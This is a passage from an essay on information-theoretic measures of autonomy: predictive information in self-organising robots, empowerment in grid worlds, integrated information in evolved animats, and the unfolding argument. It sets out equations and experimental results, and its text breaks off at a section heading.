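After a long time the variance $v$ of the readings stops changing, so $v = L^2v + \sigma^2$, which gives $v = \sigma^2/(1-L^2)$. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the difference between the two entropies depends only on the ratio of the variances:

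$$I(S_{t+1};S_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{v}{\sigma^2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-L^2)$$

With $L = 0.9$ this is about 1.2 bits. The noise strength cancels out, so a robot that barely trembles can score as highly as one that swings its limbs.

The score is 0.21 bits at $L = 0.5$ and 2.83 bits at 0.99, and it grows without limit as $L$ approaches 1. It grows because disturbances fade more slowly when $L$ is larger, which spreads the readings over a wider range, while each reading still predicts the next to within the same noise. At $L = 1$ a disturbance never fades, and above 1 it grows at every step. A controller that keeps raising predictive information therefore pushes the robot towards instability. In a linear system, the readings eventually diverge and predictive information is no longer defined.

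Motors have limits, which prevent this. Martius and colleagues model a single neuron that drives a motor and receives the result back as its next reading:

$$s_t = \tanh(C\,s_{t-1} + h) + \xi_t$$

The function tanh maps its input to between -1 and 1. $C$ is the strength of the feedback, and $h$ is a threshold that biases the neuron towards positive or negative output. When $h$ is 0, the reading returns to 0 after a disturbance if $C$ is below 1, and has two stable values, one positive and one negative, if $C$ is above 1. If $C$ is very large, the output is nearly always close to 1 or -1, so the next reading depends only on the sign of the present one and predictive information cannot exceed 1 bit. The best value of $C$ is slightly above 1, where the neuron has two stable states but still responds to noise.

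### The time-local measure and its learning rule

A robot that keeps changing what it does has no fixed distribution of readings from which to calculate predictive information. Martius and colleagues therefore use a short window that begins with a known reading $\tau$ steps ago:

$$I_\tau = I(S_t;S_{t-1}|S_{t-\tau}=s_{t-\tau})$$

Ordinary conditional mutual information averages over all possible starting readings, but time-local predictive information uses only the one that occurred, so it describes the robot's present situation.

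With a window of one step, $S_{t-1}$ is itself the known starting point and can carry no information. Two steps is the shortest useful window. Let $L$ now be the factor by which a small change in one reading changes the next. Noise enters at both steps, and the first noise term passes through the loop once before it reaches the final reading. The final reading therefore departs from its predicted value by $\xi_t + L\xi_{t-1}$, which has a variance of $(1+L^2)\sigma^2$. Someone who knows the reading in between faces only the variance $\sigma^2$, so

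$$I_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+L^2)$$

This stays finite even when $L$ is above 1. For the linear process with $L = 0.9$ it is 0.43 bits, and it rises to the 1.2 bits calculated above as the window lengthens. For a robot with many sensors, the ratio of variances becomes a ratio of the determinants of two covariance matrices, one describing how the readings vary together and the other how the noise does.

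The learning rule changes $C$ and $h$ in whichever direction raises $I_2$. Write $a$ for the neuron's output and $s$ for the reading it received. The slope of tanh is $1-a^2$, so $L = C(1-a^2)$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial C} = L\left(\frac{1}{C} - 2sa\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = -2La$$

With natural logarithms, the derivative of $I_2$ with respect to $L$ is $L/(1+L^2)$. Multiplying the two and adding an update rate $\varepsilon$ gives

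$$\Delta C = \varepsilon\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2C} - sa\right), \qquad \Delta h = -\varepsilon\gamma a, \qquad \gamma = \frac{2L^2}{1+L^2}$$

The term $1/(2C)$ strengthens the feedback, and $sa$ weakens it when input and output are both large, which keeps the neuron away from its limits. The threshold always moves against the current output.

Suppose $C$ is fixed at 1.2, there is no noise, and the neuron is in its positive state with $h$ at 0. Its output is 0.66 and $I_2$ is 0.27 bits. Because the output is positive, $h$ falls, which makes the positive state less stable and raises $L$. When $h$ reaches about -0.06, $I_2$ has risen to 0.5 bits and the positive state disappears. The neuron jumps to its negative state, the information drops, and $h$ rises until the neuron jumps back. If $C$ can also change, it increases until it fluctuates around 1.2, and the same oscillation begins.

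The neuron thus never settles at a maximum of information. Martius and colleagues call the process exploration rather than learning because they think the robot learns nothing. They also stress that the process needs no random numbers. They argue that a robot that varies its actions with a random number generator is heteronomous, because a procedure outside its own dynamics decides what it does.

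In a robot with many joints, the change in each connection is the difference between two products of the activities at its two ends. Neuroscientists call such a rule Hebbian, after the idea that a connection strengthens when both ends are active together. Ay, Bernigau and colleagues had already derived Hebbian rules for linear systems in *Information-driven self-organization* (2011). In a two-dimensional system that imitated a body with a hidden tendency to oscillate, raising predictive information amplified the oscillation. The drive can thus find movements that suit a body without a description of that body.

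### Chains of wheeled robots

An early experiment measured a two-wheeled robot's predictive information, which is the information between its past and future sensor readings, without maximising it. As the robot moved around an arena with obstacles, predictive information was highest for behaviour that both explored the arena and was sensitive to the surroundings.

Zahedi and colleagues then let simulated robots maximise the quantity. Each robot was a disc 10 centimetres wide with two wheels, in an empty arena of 8 by 8 metres. Some robots ran alone, and hinges joined others into chains of three or five. A robot sensed only the actual speeds of its wheels and controlled only their target speeds, with each speed sorted into one of four ranges. In some runs one controller drove both wheels of a robot, and in others each wheel had its own. Controllers could affect one another only through the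 pull of the chain.

Each controller followed the same procedure at every step:

1. Update its record of how often each reading occurs.
2. Update its estimate of which reading follows each combination of reading and action.
3. Calculate from these how a change in its policy would change the predictive information.
4. Shift the policy slightly in the direction that raises it.

After a million updates, or about 27.5 simulated hours, predictive information had risen in all six set-ups. To compare them, Zahedi and colleagues recalculated it for each robot from the recorded wheel speeds, using 30 ranges per wheel, which allows at most 9.81 bits:

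| Robots in the chain | One controller per robot | One controller per wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 bits | 4.01 bits |
| 3 | 1.59 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 5 | 1.70 bits | 2.39 bits |

A chain can move only if most of its robots pull the same way, so Zahedi and colleagues judged coordination by how widely the middle robot travelled in a short period. For every chain length, separate wheel controllers produced more predictive information and wider travel. Across lengths, however, single robots had the most predictive information, but the chain of five with ten controllers was the fastest to explore well. Zahedi and colleagues warn that a rise in average predictive information does not by itself show how a robot's behaviour has changed.

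The lone robot's learned behaviour illustrates the warning. Its wheel controllers reached 1.80 of a possible 2 bits, measured with their own four speed ranges. While the robot drove in a straight line, each wheel alternated between a fast and a slower range at every step, and from the slower range it had a 5% chance of changing direction. The wheel's readings therefore varied a lot and were almost perfectly predictable, largely because inertia kept the wheel from reaching a new speed at once.

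The chains travelled far for a different reason. In the chain of three, each controller kept its wheel's direction with a probability of about 0.6. To reverse the chain, about four controllers had to switch together, with a probability of roughly $0.4^4$, or 0.026. The chain therefore kept rolling for long stretches, although each controller got information about the other robots only through its own wheel.

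### An armband and a humanoid

Martius and colleagues tested the time-local rule on two simulated robots with many joints. The first, called Armband, is a loop of segments with 18 joints, each driven by a single neuron that senses only its own joint. A wheel-shaped loop would roll by itself, but the motors are too weak to pull the robot into that shape. With fixed feedback strengths and thresholds at 0, the robot hardly moved from its place at any setting. When the learning rule changed the thresholds, it began to roll if the update rate was high enough. It climbed over an obstacle and reversed at a wall. It stopped when the researchers set the update rate to 0 for a few seconds, and started again when they restored the rule.

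The control run makes this good evidence that the rule causes the rolling. It also shows that the coordination depends on the body, because the segments transmit each joint's movement to all the others.

The second robot was a humanoid with 17 joints, all driven by one controller. Martius and colleagues placed it on flat ground, hung it from a bungee-like spring, attached it to a high bar, or dropped it into a narrow pit. In each setting they ran it for 40 simulated minutes from three slightly different poses, always with the same initial controller. They compared the controller's connection strengths throughout the runs. The strengths grouped by setting rather than by starting pose, and those from the pit were the most distinctive. The robot's surroundings had shaped its controller, even though it sensed only its own joint angles.

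They also measured how many independent directions of movement were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the joint angles. A walking robot needs few, because its joints move together, while random motor commands need nearly as many as there are joints. The humanoid needed few over short periods and more over long ones, because it kept switching from one coordinated movement to another, and some movements reappeared later. The movements were less complex with fixed controllers.

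### Adding a task

If the drive makes a robot explore what its body can do, it should help the robot learn a task. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, tested this by adding a small multiple of the predictive information to the reward for a task. For comparison, they also tried adding entropy, the first term of the formula, which favours varied readings whether or not they are predictable. The learning method tried random changes to the controller and repeatedly adjusted it towards those that increased the reward.

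In the first task, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, and earned a reward only while the pole was within 5 degrees of upright. Balancing conflicts with maximising predictive information, because a balanced pole gives nearly constant readings. Over 100 runs, predictive information sped up early learning, but the benefit was not significant and depended on choosing the right weight. Plain entropy improved learning speed and the result at every weight tested.

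In the second task, a six-legged robot with a well-suited controller had to walk as far as possible on flat ground. The robot learned quickly without help, and neither addition had a noticeable effect.

The third task was the hardest. A six-legged robot with a general-purpose controller of 156 parameters had to escape from a walled enclosure, and earned nothing until it was outside. With predictive information weighted at 1%, the robot needed far fewer rounds of learning before it escaped reliably:

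| Height of the walls | With predictive information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No walls | 250 | 500 |
| 0.1 metres | 350 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 metres | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |

The robots with the added drive ended up no better than the others, however, and sometimes worse. Plain entropy sped up learning and reduced final performance by similar amounts, and predictive information never did better than plain entropy in the three tasks. The speed-up therefore seems to come from trying many different things until one earns a reward, and the experiments give no sign that the predictability term contributes. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that one should not generally combine predictive information with a reward in this way.

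These results concern one way of combining the two, with a constant weight. Zahedi and colleagues suggest reducing the weight over time, which might avoid the loss at the end, though they had not done so because it gradually switches the drive off. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a snake-like robot evolved a more robust way of moving when fitness included predictive information than when it depended only on distance travelled.

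### Empowerment

Predictive information depends on what a robot actually does, whereas the drive that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* depends on what an agent could do. They observe that animals seek dominance, people seek money and power, and players of some board games try to keep many moves available. Keeping options open is useful to someone who doesn't yet know what they want.

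Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. For a sequence of $n$ actions $A_t^n = (A_t,\ldots,A_{t+n-1})$, it is

$$E_n = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;S_{t+n})$$

An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of 0.

An agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and its sensor shows its position. The outcome of each action is certain, so $H(S_{t+1}|A_t)$ is 0 and the mutual information is the entropy of the resulting position. This entropy is largest when all reachable positions are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells. Away from the walls, the agent can reach five cells, and its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and have the same result as staying, which leaves three cells and an empowerment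 of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

An agent in the open can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, and an agent in a corner can reach $(n+1)(n+2)/2$. For five steps, these are 61 and 21 cells, or 5.93 and 4.39 bits. The walls that made the corner the easiest place to reach in Archer and colleagues' grid also leave an agent there with the fewest options.

Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the open grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it in three cases. They used the same calculation each time, and it has no term specific to boxes. If the box cannot move, it blocks some paths, and empowerment falls to as low as 5.86 bits, or about 58 reachable cells. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment rises to as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, empowerment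 is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box.

In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be highest in the cells with the shortest average distance to all others. Klyubin and colleagues point out that this relationship would not hold if the maze contained a predator. Once the agent is dead, all actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is 0. An agent that plans to keep its empowerment high would therefore avoid the predator without a separate instruction to survive.

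Empowerment and predictive information can disagree completely:

| Situation | Predictive information | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the open that never moves | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Agent in the open that circles through four cells | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Passenger on a train that circles through four stations | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Agent locked in place | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The passenger's readings are varied and predictable, but the passenger's actions don't affect them. Sensor recordings are enough to calculate predictive information, while calculating empowerment requires knowing the consequences of actions the agent never takes. The two drives also lead to different behaviour. Balancing a pole conflicts with maximising predictive information, yet Martius and colleagues cite work that used empowerment as a drive in the same problem. This makes sense because a controller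 can tip an upright pole either way but may be unable to lift a fallen one.

### Does it only look purposeful?

An Armband that meets a wall and rolls back looks as if it has decided to leave. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) refers to videos in which robots with drives of this kind appear playful. It adds that a robot maximising predictive information compares its sensor channels without any prior meaning attached to them. An earlier experiment, *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), was by its own account the first to test how people perceive a robot driven this way. Such experiments can show when people see purpose in a machine, but they cannot establish whether the machine has one.

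A better test is to disturb the system and see whether it finds another way to the same result, as someone walking to a shop takes a different street if the usual one is closed. Armband passes a weak version of this test, because it keeps rolling after an obstacle or a collision. But it rolls in either direction, and nothing suggests that it is trying to reach a particular place. The same rule made the humanoid move differently on the bar, in the pit and on the ground, and these movements had no common outcome that an observer could call its aim.

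One could reply that the robots do have a goal, high predictive information. In that case the scientists supplied it, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's objection to assigned goals applies here too. Zahedi, Martius and Ay define an internal reward as one that does not depend on a task and uses only variables the agent has access to. By that definition the robots have an objective but no task. The objective is at least the same for every body, whereas a utility function for walking would be useless to a robot on wheels. The time-local rule does not even increase predictive information steadily, since in the single neuron the information rises until the stable state collapses and then falls again.

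Predictive information supports an inference in only one direction at best. According to *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011), it should rise as a robot learns to behave appropriately in a complex world, but maximising it would probably not lead to appropriate behaviour. The train passenger example shows that predictive information can be high without purpose or even influence. Like Aut*, it can also be close to 0 during purposeful behaviour, such as a cat waiting motionless beside a mousehole.

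Klyubin and colleagues propose a stronger hypothesis, that maximising empowerment may produce familiar behaviour such as keeping body temperature steady, moving towards light or avoiding danger. In their grids, empowerment identifies open and central places, but this does not show that maximising it would produce such behaviour. An agent with a goal also has to give up options at some point. If its food is in the corner, it must go from 2.32 bits of empowerment to 1.58 to eat. Even if every animal tended to keep its options open, empowerment would measure how much the animal could do, not what it was trying to do. A prisoner digging a tunnel, for example, has a clear goal but very little empowerment.

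## Autonomy as internal causal structure

The measures so far treat a system's state as a single variable $X$, regardless of the system's parts. Two networks that run through matching sequences of states get the same Aut, even if the parts of one depend on each other and the parts of the other barely interact. Larissa Albantakis, Giulio Tononi and colleagues think this difference matters because a system is an agent in its own right only if its parts constrain one another in a way that disappears when the system is divided. Otherwise, in their view, there is no single thing that could be autonomous, however well the parts perform together.

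Tononi developed integrated information, the measure behind this view, for his integrated information theory of consciousness. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) call a set of elements that passes the test a "self-defined causal entity", because its own mechanisms fix its borders. They do not discuss autonomy, but Albantakis applied the idea to it in 2021.

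Two clocks, each with two lights P and Q, show what the measure adds. In the ring clock, P takes Q's last state and Q takes the opposite of P's last state, so the clock cycles through 00, 01, 11 and 10, where 1 means on and P comes first. In the counter, P flips at every step and Q flips whenever P was on, so it cycles through 00, 10, 01 and 11. Next to a random environment, both clocks have an Aut and an Aut* of 2 bits. But each light in the ring clock depends on the other, while P in the counter would behave the same without Q.

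### Cutting a system at its weakest point

Integrated information theory has gone through several versions. The third, which Albantakis and colleagues used in 2014, works like this:

1. Put the system into every possible state, each equally often, and record which state follows.
2. Take one element, or a combination of elements, and work out what its present state implies about the system's previous and next states. An exclusive-or gate that is on, for example, implies that exactly one of its two inputs was on a step earlier.
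3. Replace some of the connections involved with random noise, and measure how much less the present state then implies. The smallest loss over all ways of doing this is $\varphi$, or small phi. If it is above 0, the element or combination counts as a concept.
4. Divide the whole system in two, put noise on the connections that run from one part to the other, in one direction only, and measure how much the set of concepts changes. The smallest change over all such cuts is $\Phi$, or big phi.
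5. Repeat step 4 for every subset of the elements. The subset with the highest $\Phi$ is the main complex.

The loss in step 3 is the cost of turning one probability distribution into another, which is the amount of probability moved times the number of elements that differ between the two states. Moving a probability of 0.25 from state 110 to state 001 costs 0.75, because all three elements differ. One calculates the loss separately for the previous and the next state and keeps the smaller:

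$$\varphi = \min(\varphi_{\text{cause}}, \varphi_{\text{effect}})$$

An element therefore counts only if the system both affects it and responds to it. In the ring clock, Q's previous and next states can be known with certainty from P's state. With noise on the connections, Q's two states would be equally likely at both times. Changing from certainty to equal odds moves a probability of 0.5 by one element, so $\varphi$ is 0.5 for P, and likewise for Q.

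If $C$ is the set of concepts and $C_{\text{cut}}$ the set that remains after a one-way cut, then

$$\Phi = \min_{\text{cuts}} D(C, C_{\text{cut}})$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two sets that extends the same idea of cost. Noise on the connection from P to Q in the ring clock leaves P without an effect and Q without a cause, so both concepts disappear. Noise in the other direction also removes both, so $\Phi$ is above 0. In the counter, nothing runs from Q to P. A cut in that direction changes nothing, and $\Phi$ is 0.

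The same reasoning applies to every feed-forward network, in which influence runs from the sensors towards the motors and never returns. Such a network always has a split where the later part sends nothing back to the earlier part. Cutting in that direction removes nothing, so the smallest change is 0, and the same is true of every subset of the elements. Elements that feed back into themselves don't change this result, because cuts only run between elements. A one-bit clock therefore has no main complex, even though it has the highest Aut possible for a one-bit system. Sensors that only send signals and motors that only receive them can't be part of a main complex either.

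Step 1 covers every possible state, but $\Phi$ still depends on the system's current state. Albantakis and colleagues averaged $\Phi$ over the states each simulated creature went through.

### Evolving a network

To find out when integration is useful, researchers evolve animats, simulated creatures with a small network that links sensors to motors. Selection depends only on how well an animat does its task, so nobody has to decide in advance whether its network should be integrated. The 2014 experiments used this procedure:

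1. Start with 100 animats whose elements have no connections.
2. Give each a genome, a string of at least 1,000 whole numbers from 0 to 255. A gene starts wherever 42 and 213 stand next to each other. The numbers that follow specify a logic gate, including which elements it reads, which it sets, and what output it gives for each input.
3. Test every animat on 128 trials and record the fraction $F$ that it gets right.
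4. Draw the next 100 animats from these, with probabilities proportional to $1.02^{128F}$, so that each extra correct trial raises an animat's expected number of offspring by 2%.
5. Mutate the genomes. Each number has a 0.5% chance of changing, and now and then a stretch of the genome disappears or doubles.
6. Repeat for 60,000 generations, then choose one animat from the last generation and trace its ancestors back to the start.

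The last step produces the line of descent. Each animat has only one parent, so the line is unique and contains every mutation that led to the final animat, in order. The choice of final animat hardly matters, because the ancestral lines of a population soon merge when traced back. Researchers can then calculate integrated information along the line and compare it with the score at each point.

### A maze that requires memory

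*Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier experiment, in which animats evolved to cross a maze of parallel walls with one door in each. Each animat had six sensors, two motors and four internal elements. While it stood in a door, one sensor showed whether the next door lay to the right. This signal vanished as soon as the animat moved on, so to use it, the animat had to store it until it reached the next wall.

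Edlund and colleagues ran the experiment 64 times, each with 300 animats and 50,000 generations. They changed the maze every 100 generations and also tested the animats on ten new mazes to check whether they had evolved a general way of navigating. In the best run, the animats began to store the signal around generation 15,000 and ended at 88% of the maximum score. A hand-written controller reached only 93%, because all gates had to be slightly random.

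Near the end of the runs, the score had very different rank correlations with three quantities:

| Quantity | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Integrated information of the main complex | 0.937 |
| Information between the sensor readings and the next movement | 0.63 |
| Information between successive states of the whole network | 0.335 |

The last quantity is Aut* with the sensors and motors included in $X$. Edlund and colleagues suggest that the second quantity is inadequate when an animat relies on memory, because its movements then depend on more than its latest sensor readings. But the second quantity still predicted the score well in some runs with memory, and they could not explain why.

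The first correlation is strong, but it comes partly from a split between two groups of runs. Animats that used the door signal mostly scored above 70%, while those that didn't scored below about 60%. A measure that detected only whether an animat used the signal would also correlate strongly with the score.

The 2011 calculation also used an older version of integrated information. It divides the network into parts $X^{(i)}$ and compares how well each part's next state reveals its present one with how well the whole network's does:

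$$\sum_i H(X^{(i)}_t|X^{(i)}_{t+1}) - H(X_t|X_{t+1})$$

Integrated information is the value for the weakest division, found after correcting for the size of the parts. This formula uses the states an animat actually visited, and its cuts work in both directions at once. It gives the ring clock 2 bits and the counter 1 bit. The counter's second light never affects its first, so the formula does not require feedback. The main complexes in the maze animats usually consisted of sensors and motors, and occasionally included the memory element. The 2014 version would exclude those sensors and motors unless they both received and sent signals within the complex. The 2011 result is therefore good evidence that successful animats combine several sources of information, but weak evidence that they need the kind of integration the later theory requires.

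Network size was another limitation. Ten elements can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans* in about $4.8\times10^{457}$, which is too many to check. These experiments therefore use networks of about a dozen elements.

### Information that the sensors no longer show

An animat that remembers the door signal has information about the maze that its sensors no longer provide. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, measure this kind of information and call it representation:

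$$R = I(Y_t;X_t|S_t)$$

Here $X$ covers the internal elements and the motors but not the sensors. A camera's internal state may share a lot of information with the scene, but its sensor chip accounts for all of it, so $R$ is 0. An animat that stores the door signal has an $R$ of 1 bit on the way to the next wall if the signal is on half the time and the other sensors don't reveal it.

They tested the measure on a game in which blocks fall diagonally through a 20 by 20 grid. The animat had to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. Its four sensors had a gap in the middle that made most readings ambiguous, so it had to compare readings from at least two moments. They evolved networks of logic gates in 200 runs and artificial neural networks with the same number of elements in another 200.

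After 10,000 generations, logic-gate networks played perfectly from all 80 starting positions in 18 runs. No neural network played perfectly, and the best made 77 correct decisions. $R$ rose during evolution in both kinds of network. At the end of the runs, it correlated with the score among the logic-gate networks (0.55) but not significantly among the neural networks (-0.10). Marstaller and colleagues speculate that memories formed less easily in neural networks because each gate could only add up its inputs and apply a fixed curve.

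In the logic-gate networks, the information between sensor readings and the next movement rose and then fell, while $R$ kept growing. These networks' movements had come to depend more on their internal states. Both kinds of network carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about its present state, which fits a task that requires comparing readings over time.

$R$ depends on which features of the world the researcher considers. Marstaller and colleagues chose four: whether a sensor was active, which side the block was on, its size and its direction of movement. Because $R$ is a conditional mutual information, it also includes synergy. A record of the animat's own last movement may by itself reveal nothing about the block but still help to interpret the sensor reading.

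$R$ also does not measure whether parts constrain one another, since two unconnected elements could each store a different fact about the block. Marstaller and colleagues calculated a simple form of integration, the information that the whole network carries forward minus what its elements carry forward separately. This measure hardly differed between the two kinds of network, although the logic-gate networks held more information about the world and played better.

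### Harder tasks and fewer sensors

Albantakis and colleagues used a similar game to compare tasks. Their animat was three units wide, with two sensors separated by a gap, two motors and at most four internal elements. Blocks moved sideways as they fell and took 36 steps to reach the bottom. Only a block at least three units wide could activate both sensors at once.

They ran each of four tasks 50 times. The last column gives the average correlation, along a line of descent, between the main complex's $\Phi$ and the score:

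| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Correlation of $\Phi$ with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 |

In Task 1, an animat can recognise the larger block as soon as both sensors are on, so it needs memory only to tell which way a block is moving. In Task 2 it also needs memory to tell the block's size, and in Task 4 it has to combine readings from at least three earlier steps.

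Animats could solve the easy tasks without integrated networks. They reached a perfect score in 13 runs of Task 1, and in seven of these their networks had a $\Phi$ of 0. Those networks stored information in two internal elements, each of which fed back into itself. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect runs ended with an integrated network. No animat was perfect in Task 4, but the network was integrated in all eight runs that passed 90%. The best network without integration reached 89.8%.

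These results show that evolution favours integration when a task needs more memory than a few separate elements can easily provide. They depend on the limit of four internal elements. An integrated network does more with the same number of elements, because combinations of elements can carry out functions that no single element does. This advantage would shrink if the number of elements were not limited.

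The animat's body, like the task, affects how much integration evolves. When Albantakis and colleagues disabled one sensor in Task 1, the average score fell to 83%, but the networks evolved significantly higher $\Phi$. The integration measures rose significantly with the score in 36 of the 50 runs, compared with 12 when both sensors worked. Disabling a motor also led to more integration. Unreliable sensors had less effect. With a 1% chance of error in each reading, integration did not increase on average. The runs that coped best with errors had significantly more concepts, but their main complexes were not significantly larger.

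An animat with two sensors can detect what an animat with one sensor has to remember, so better senses reduce the need for integration. This complicates using $\Phi$ to rank agents, because a lineage whose sensors improve may perform better while becoming less integrated.

Integrated networks also had an apparent advantage in the variety of their behaviour. Among the perfect animats in Task 1, those with integrated networks showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, compared with 44 for those without. Albantakis and colleagues expect this variety to help a population adapt when its environment changes, but they left testing this to future work.

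### The unfolding argument

Albantakis and colleagues accept that a network with a $\Phi$ of 0 could solve any task, given enough elements and time. The method is to copy a recurrent network, one with feedback, once for each time step and have each copy pass its state to the next instead of back to itself. Copying four internal elements for each step of a 36-step trial takes about 144 elements. The resulting network is feed-forward, so its $\Phi$ is 0, but it responds to every sequence of readings as the original does. A copy with a fixed number of elements works only for a limited time, because a chain of ten elements loses a signal after ten steps, but every experiment also lasts a limited time.

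In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this equivalence to argue against integrated information theory as an account of consciousness. Scientists who study consciousness rely on what people report, or on measurements that reliably match those reports. Reports are outputs, so for any recurrent network there is a feed-forward network that gives the same reports. The theory implies that only the recurrent network is conscious, but no experiment on the networks' inputs and outputs could tell them apart. One can also raise $\Phi$ without limit while keeping the outputs the same. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or outside science, since the only reason to deny that the feed-forward network is conscious is a prior belief in the theory.

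Their argument excludes measurements of brain activity as independent evidence of consciousness, and defenders of the theory object to such restrictions. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises the reply that the argument assumes behaviourism and functionalism, the views that only behaviour or function matters. On that reply, when we compare a human with a sealed box that behaves the same way, we may count what we know about the human's insides as evidence. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, likewise call for a science that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, would for now restrict the systems that consciousness science builds on, but not its methods.

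Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that the theory undermines itself. If consciousness can differ while every report stays the same, consciousness has no influence on reports, and we cannot trust the reports of experience that the theory's axioms are based on. They add that the theory "may be a good theory of something, but not of consciousness".

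That something could be autonomy. The objection about reports has less force here, because a claim about how a network's parts constrain one another doesn't depend on anyone's report. Researchers can count the elements of the recurrent network and its unrolled copy, set their states and cut their connections. The two networks will differ in their number of elements and in how they respond to these interventions, so $\Phi$ measures a real difference between them.

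It is harder to establish whether that difference is one of agency. If an agent is something that senses, remembers and acts successfully, the unrolled animat is as much an agent as the original, and $\Phi$ mainly reflects how economical the evolved network is. If an agent has to be a single thing that produces its own actions, the unrolled animat may not qualify, because each of its elements passes signals on and none receives anything back. Both animats behave alike, so we can't use their behaviour to choose between these definitions. Albantakis (2021) considered animats with equal scores but different structures in a comparison of several measures.

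A system can also be a single thing without being an agent. The ring clock has a $\Phi$ above 0 but has no sensors and does nothing to its surroundings. Seven of the Task 1 networks caught or avoided every block correctly even though their $\Phi$ is 0.

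## Can the measures tell apart agents that perform equally well?

Two networks can catch and avoid blocks equally well and still differ in $\Phi$. Researchers disagree about whether such a difference matters for agency. A good measure should be able to tell equally successful networks apart if it does, and should give them the same score if it doesn't.

Some measures cannot tell apart agents with the same input-output behaviour. Albantakis notes that this is true of the information between an agent's sensor readings and its movements, which depends only on inputs and outputs. *Memory Lens* (2016) similarly uses records of an agent's observations, actions and rewards to estimate how many bits of memory it uses, whatever the agent is made of. $\Phi$, however, depends on the wiring, so it distinguishes a recurrent network from its unrolled copy.

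Aut is computed from recorded activity, which includes the agent's internal states. If we attach a hidden clock that flips at every step and connects to nothing else, the agent's Aut rises by 1 bit without any change in its behaviour. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee equal scores for agents that perform equally well, so we have to look at examples.

### Ninety-seven networks that finish every path

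Albantakis produced a large set of examples in 2021 by evolving animats to follow a path. An animat scores for each location it visits on the path and loses 0.25 for each step off it. If it reaches the goal early, the remaining time is added to its score. Symbols mark where the path turns left or right by 45 degrees. Three sensors detect whether the animat is on the path, off it or at a turn, and one or two more detect the symbol. At most four hidden units connect the sensors to three motors, and evolution shapes both the wiring and the logic gates.

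In the easiest condition, one symbol always means left and the other always means right. In the other two conditions, which use two and four symbols, the meanings change at random from trial to trial, so an animat does best if it works out the meanings early in each trial and remembers them.

Albantakis ran 50 evolutions under each condition and took one animat from the last generation of each. She then kept the 97 animats that completed all the training paths:

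| Condition | Animats that completed every path | Average number of connected hidden units | Observed Aut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, fixed meanings | 50 of 50 | 1.9 | about 0 bits |
| Two symbols, changing meanings | 31 of 50 | 3.4 | about 1 bit |
| Four symbols, changing meanings | 16 of 50 | 3.4 | about 1 bit |

All 97 agents also passed a test on two new paths, but their networks differ. In every condition, some networks have hidden units that influence one another in a loop. In others, influence between units runs only one way, though a unit may also feed back into itself.

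### One bit of memory

To calculate Aut, Albantakis took the hidden and motor units as the system $X$ and used the last four sensor readings in place of the environment's history. Because the gates are deterministic, this gives

$$\text{Aut} = H(X_t|S_{t-1},S_{t-2},S_{t-3},S_{t-4})$$

This measure is how uncertain an observer would be about the network's state after seeing its last four sensor readings. When the symbols' meanings are fixed, almost no uncertainty remains. When the meanings change between trials, about one bit remains, probably about what the symbols mean in the current trial. The animat learned this more than four steps earlier, so the observer can't infer it from the last four readings.

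Within each condition, Aut was nearly the same for networks with very different wiring. It reflected the need for memory without any description of the task, which makes it useful for studying what a task demands. But if autonomy depends on a system's internal organisation, Aut's insensitivity to wiring is a problem.

It is also doubtful whether the remembered bit is the animat's own contribution. As with the recorder of random bits, Albantakis expects that it might disappear if the calculation included more past readings. It would probably disappear at once for an observer who could see the environment, including the rule for the present trial. In a noisy network, Aut may measure only the noise if the history is long enough. Albantakis still argues against discounting memory altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

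Aut* gave different averages in the three conditions, and its highest values in each came from networks with loops. But it is a poor guide to self-determination in these animats. Its correlation with the entropy of the network's states was 0.99, so it mostly reflects how varied the network's activity is. Albantakis also included the sensors in $X$ for this calculation, so a hidden unit that only copies a sensor raises Aut*. The network's present state predicts the copy, even though the environment determined what the sensor showed.

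### Setting states that the task never produces

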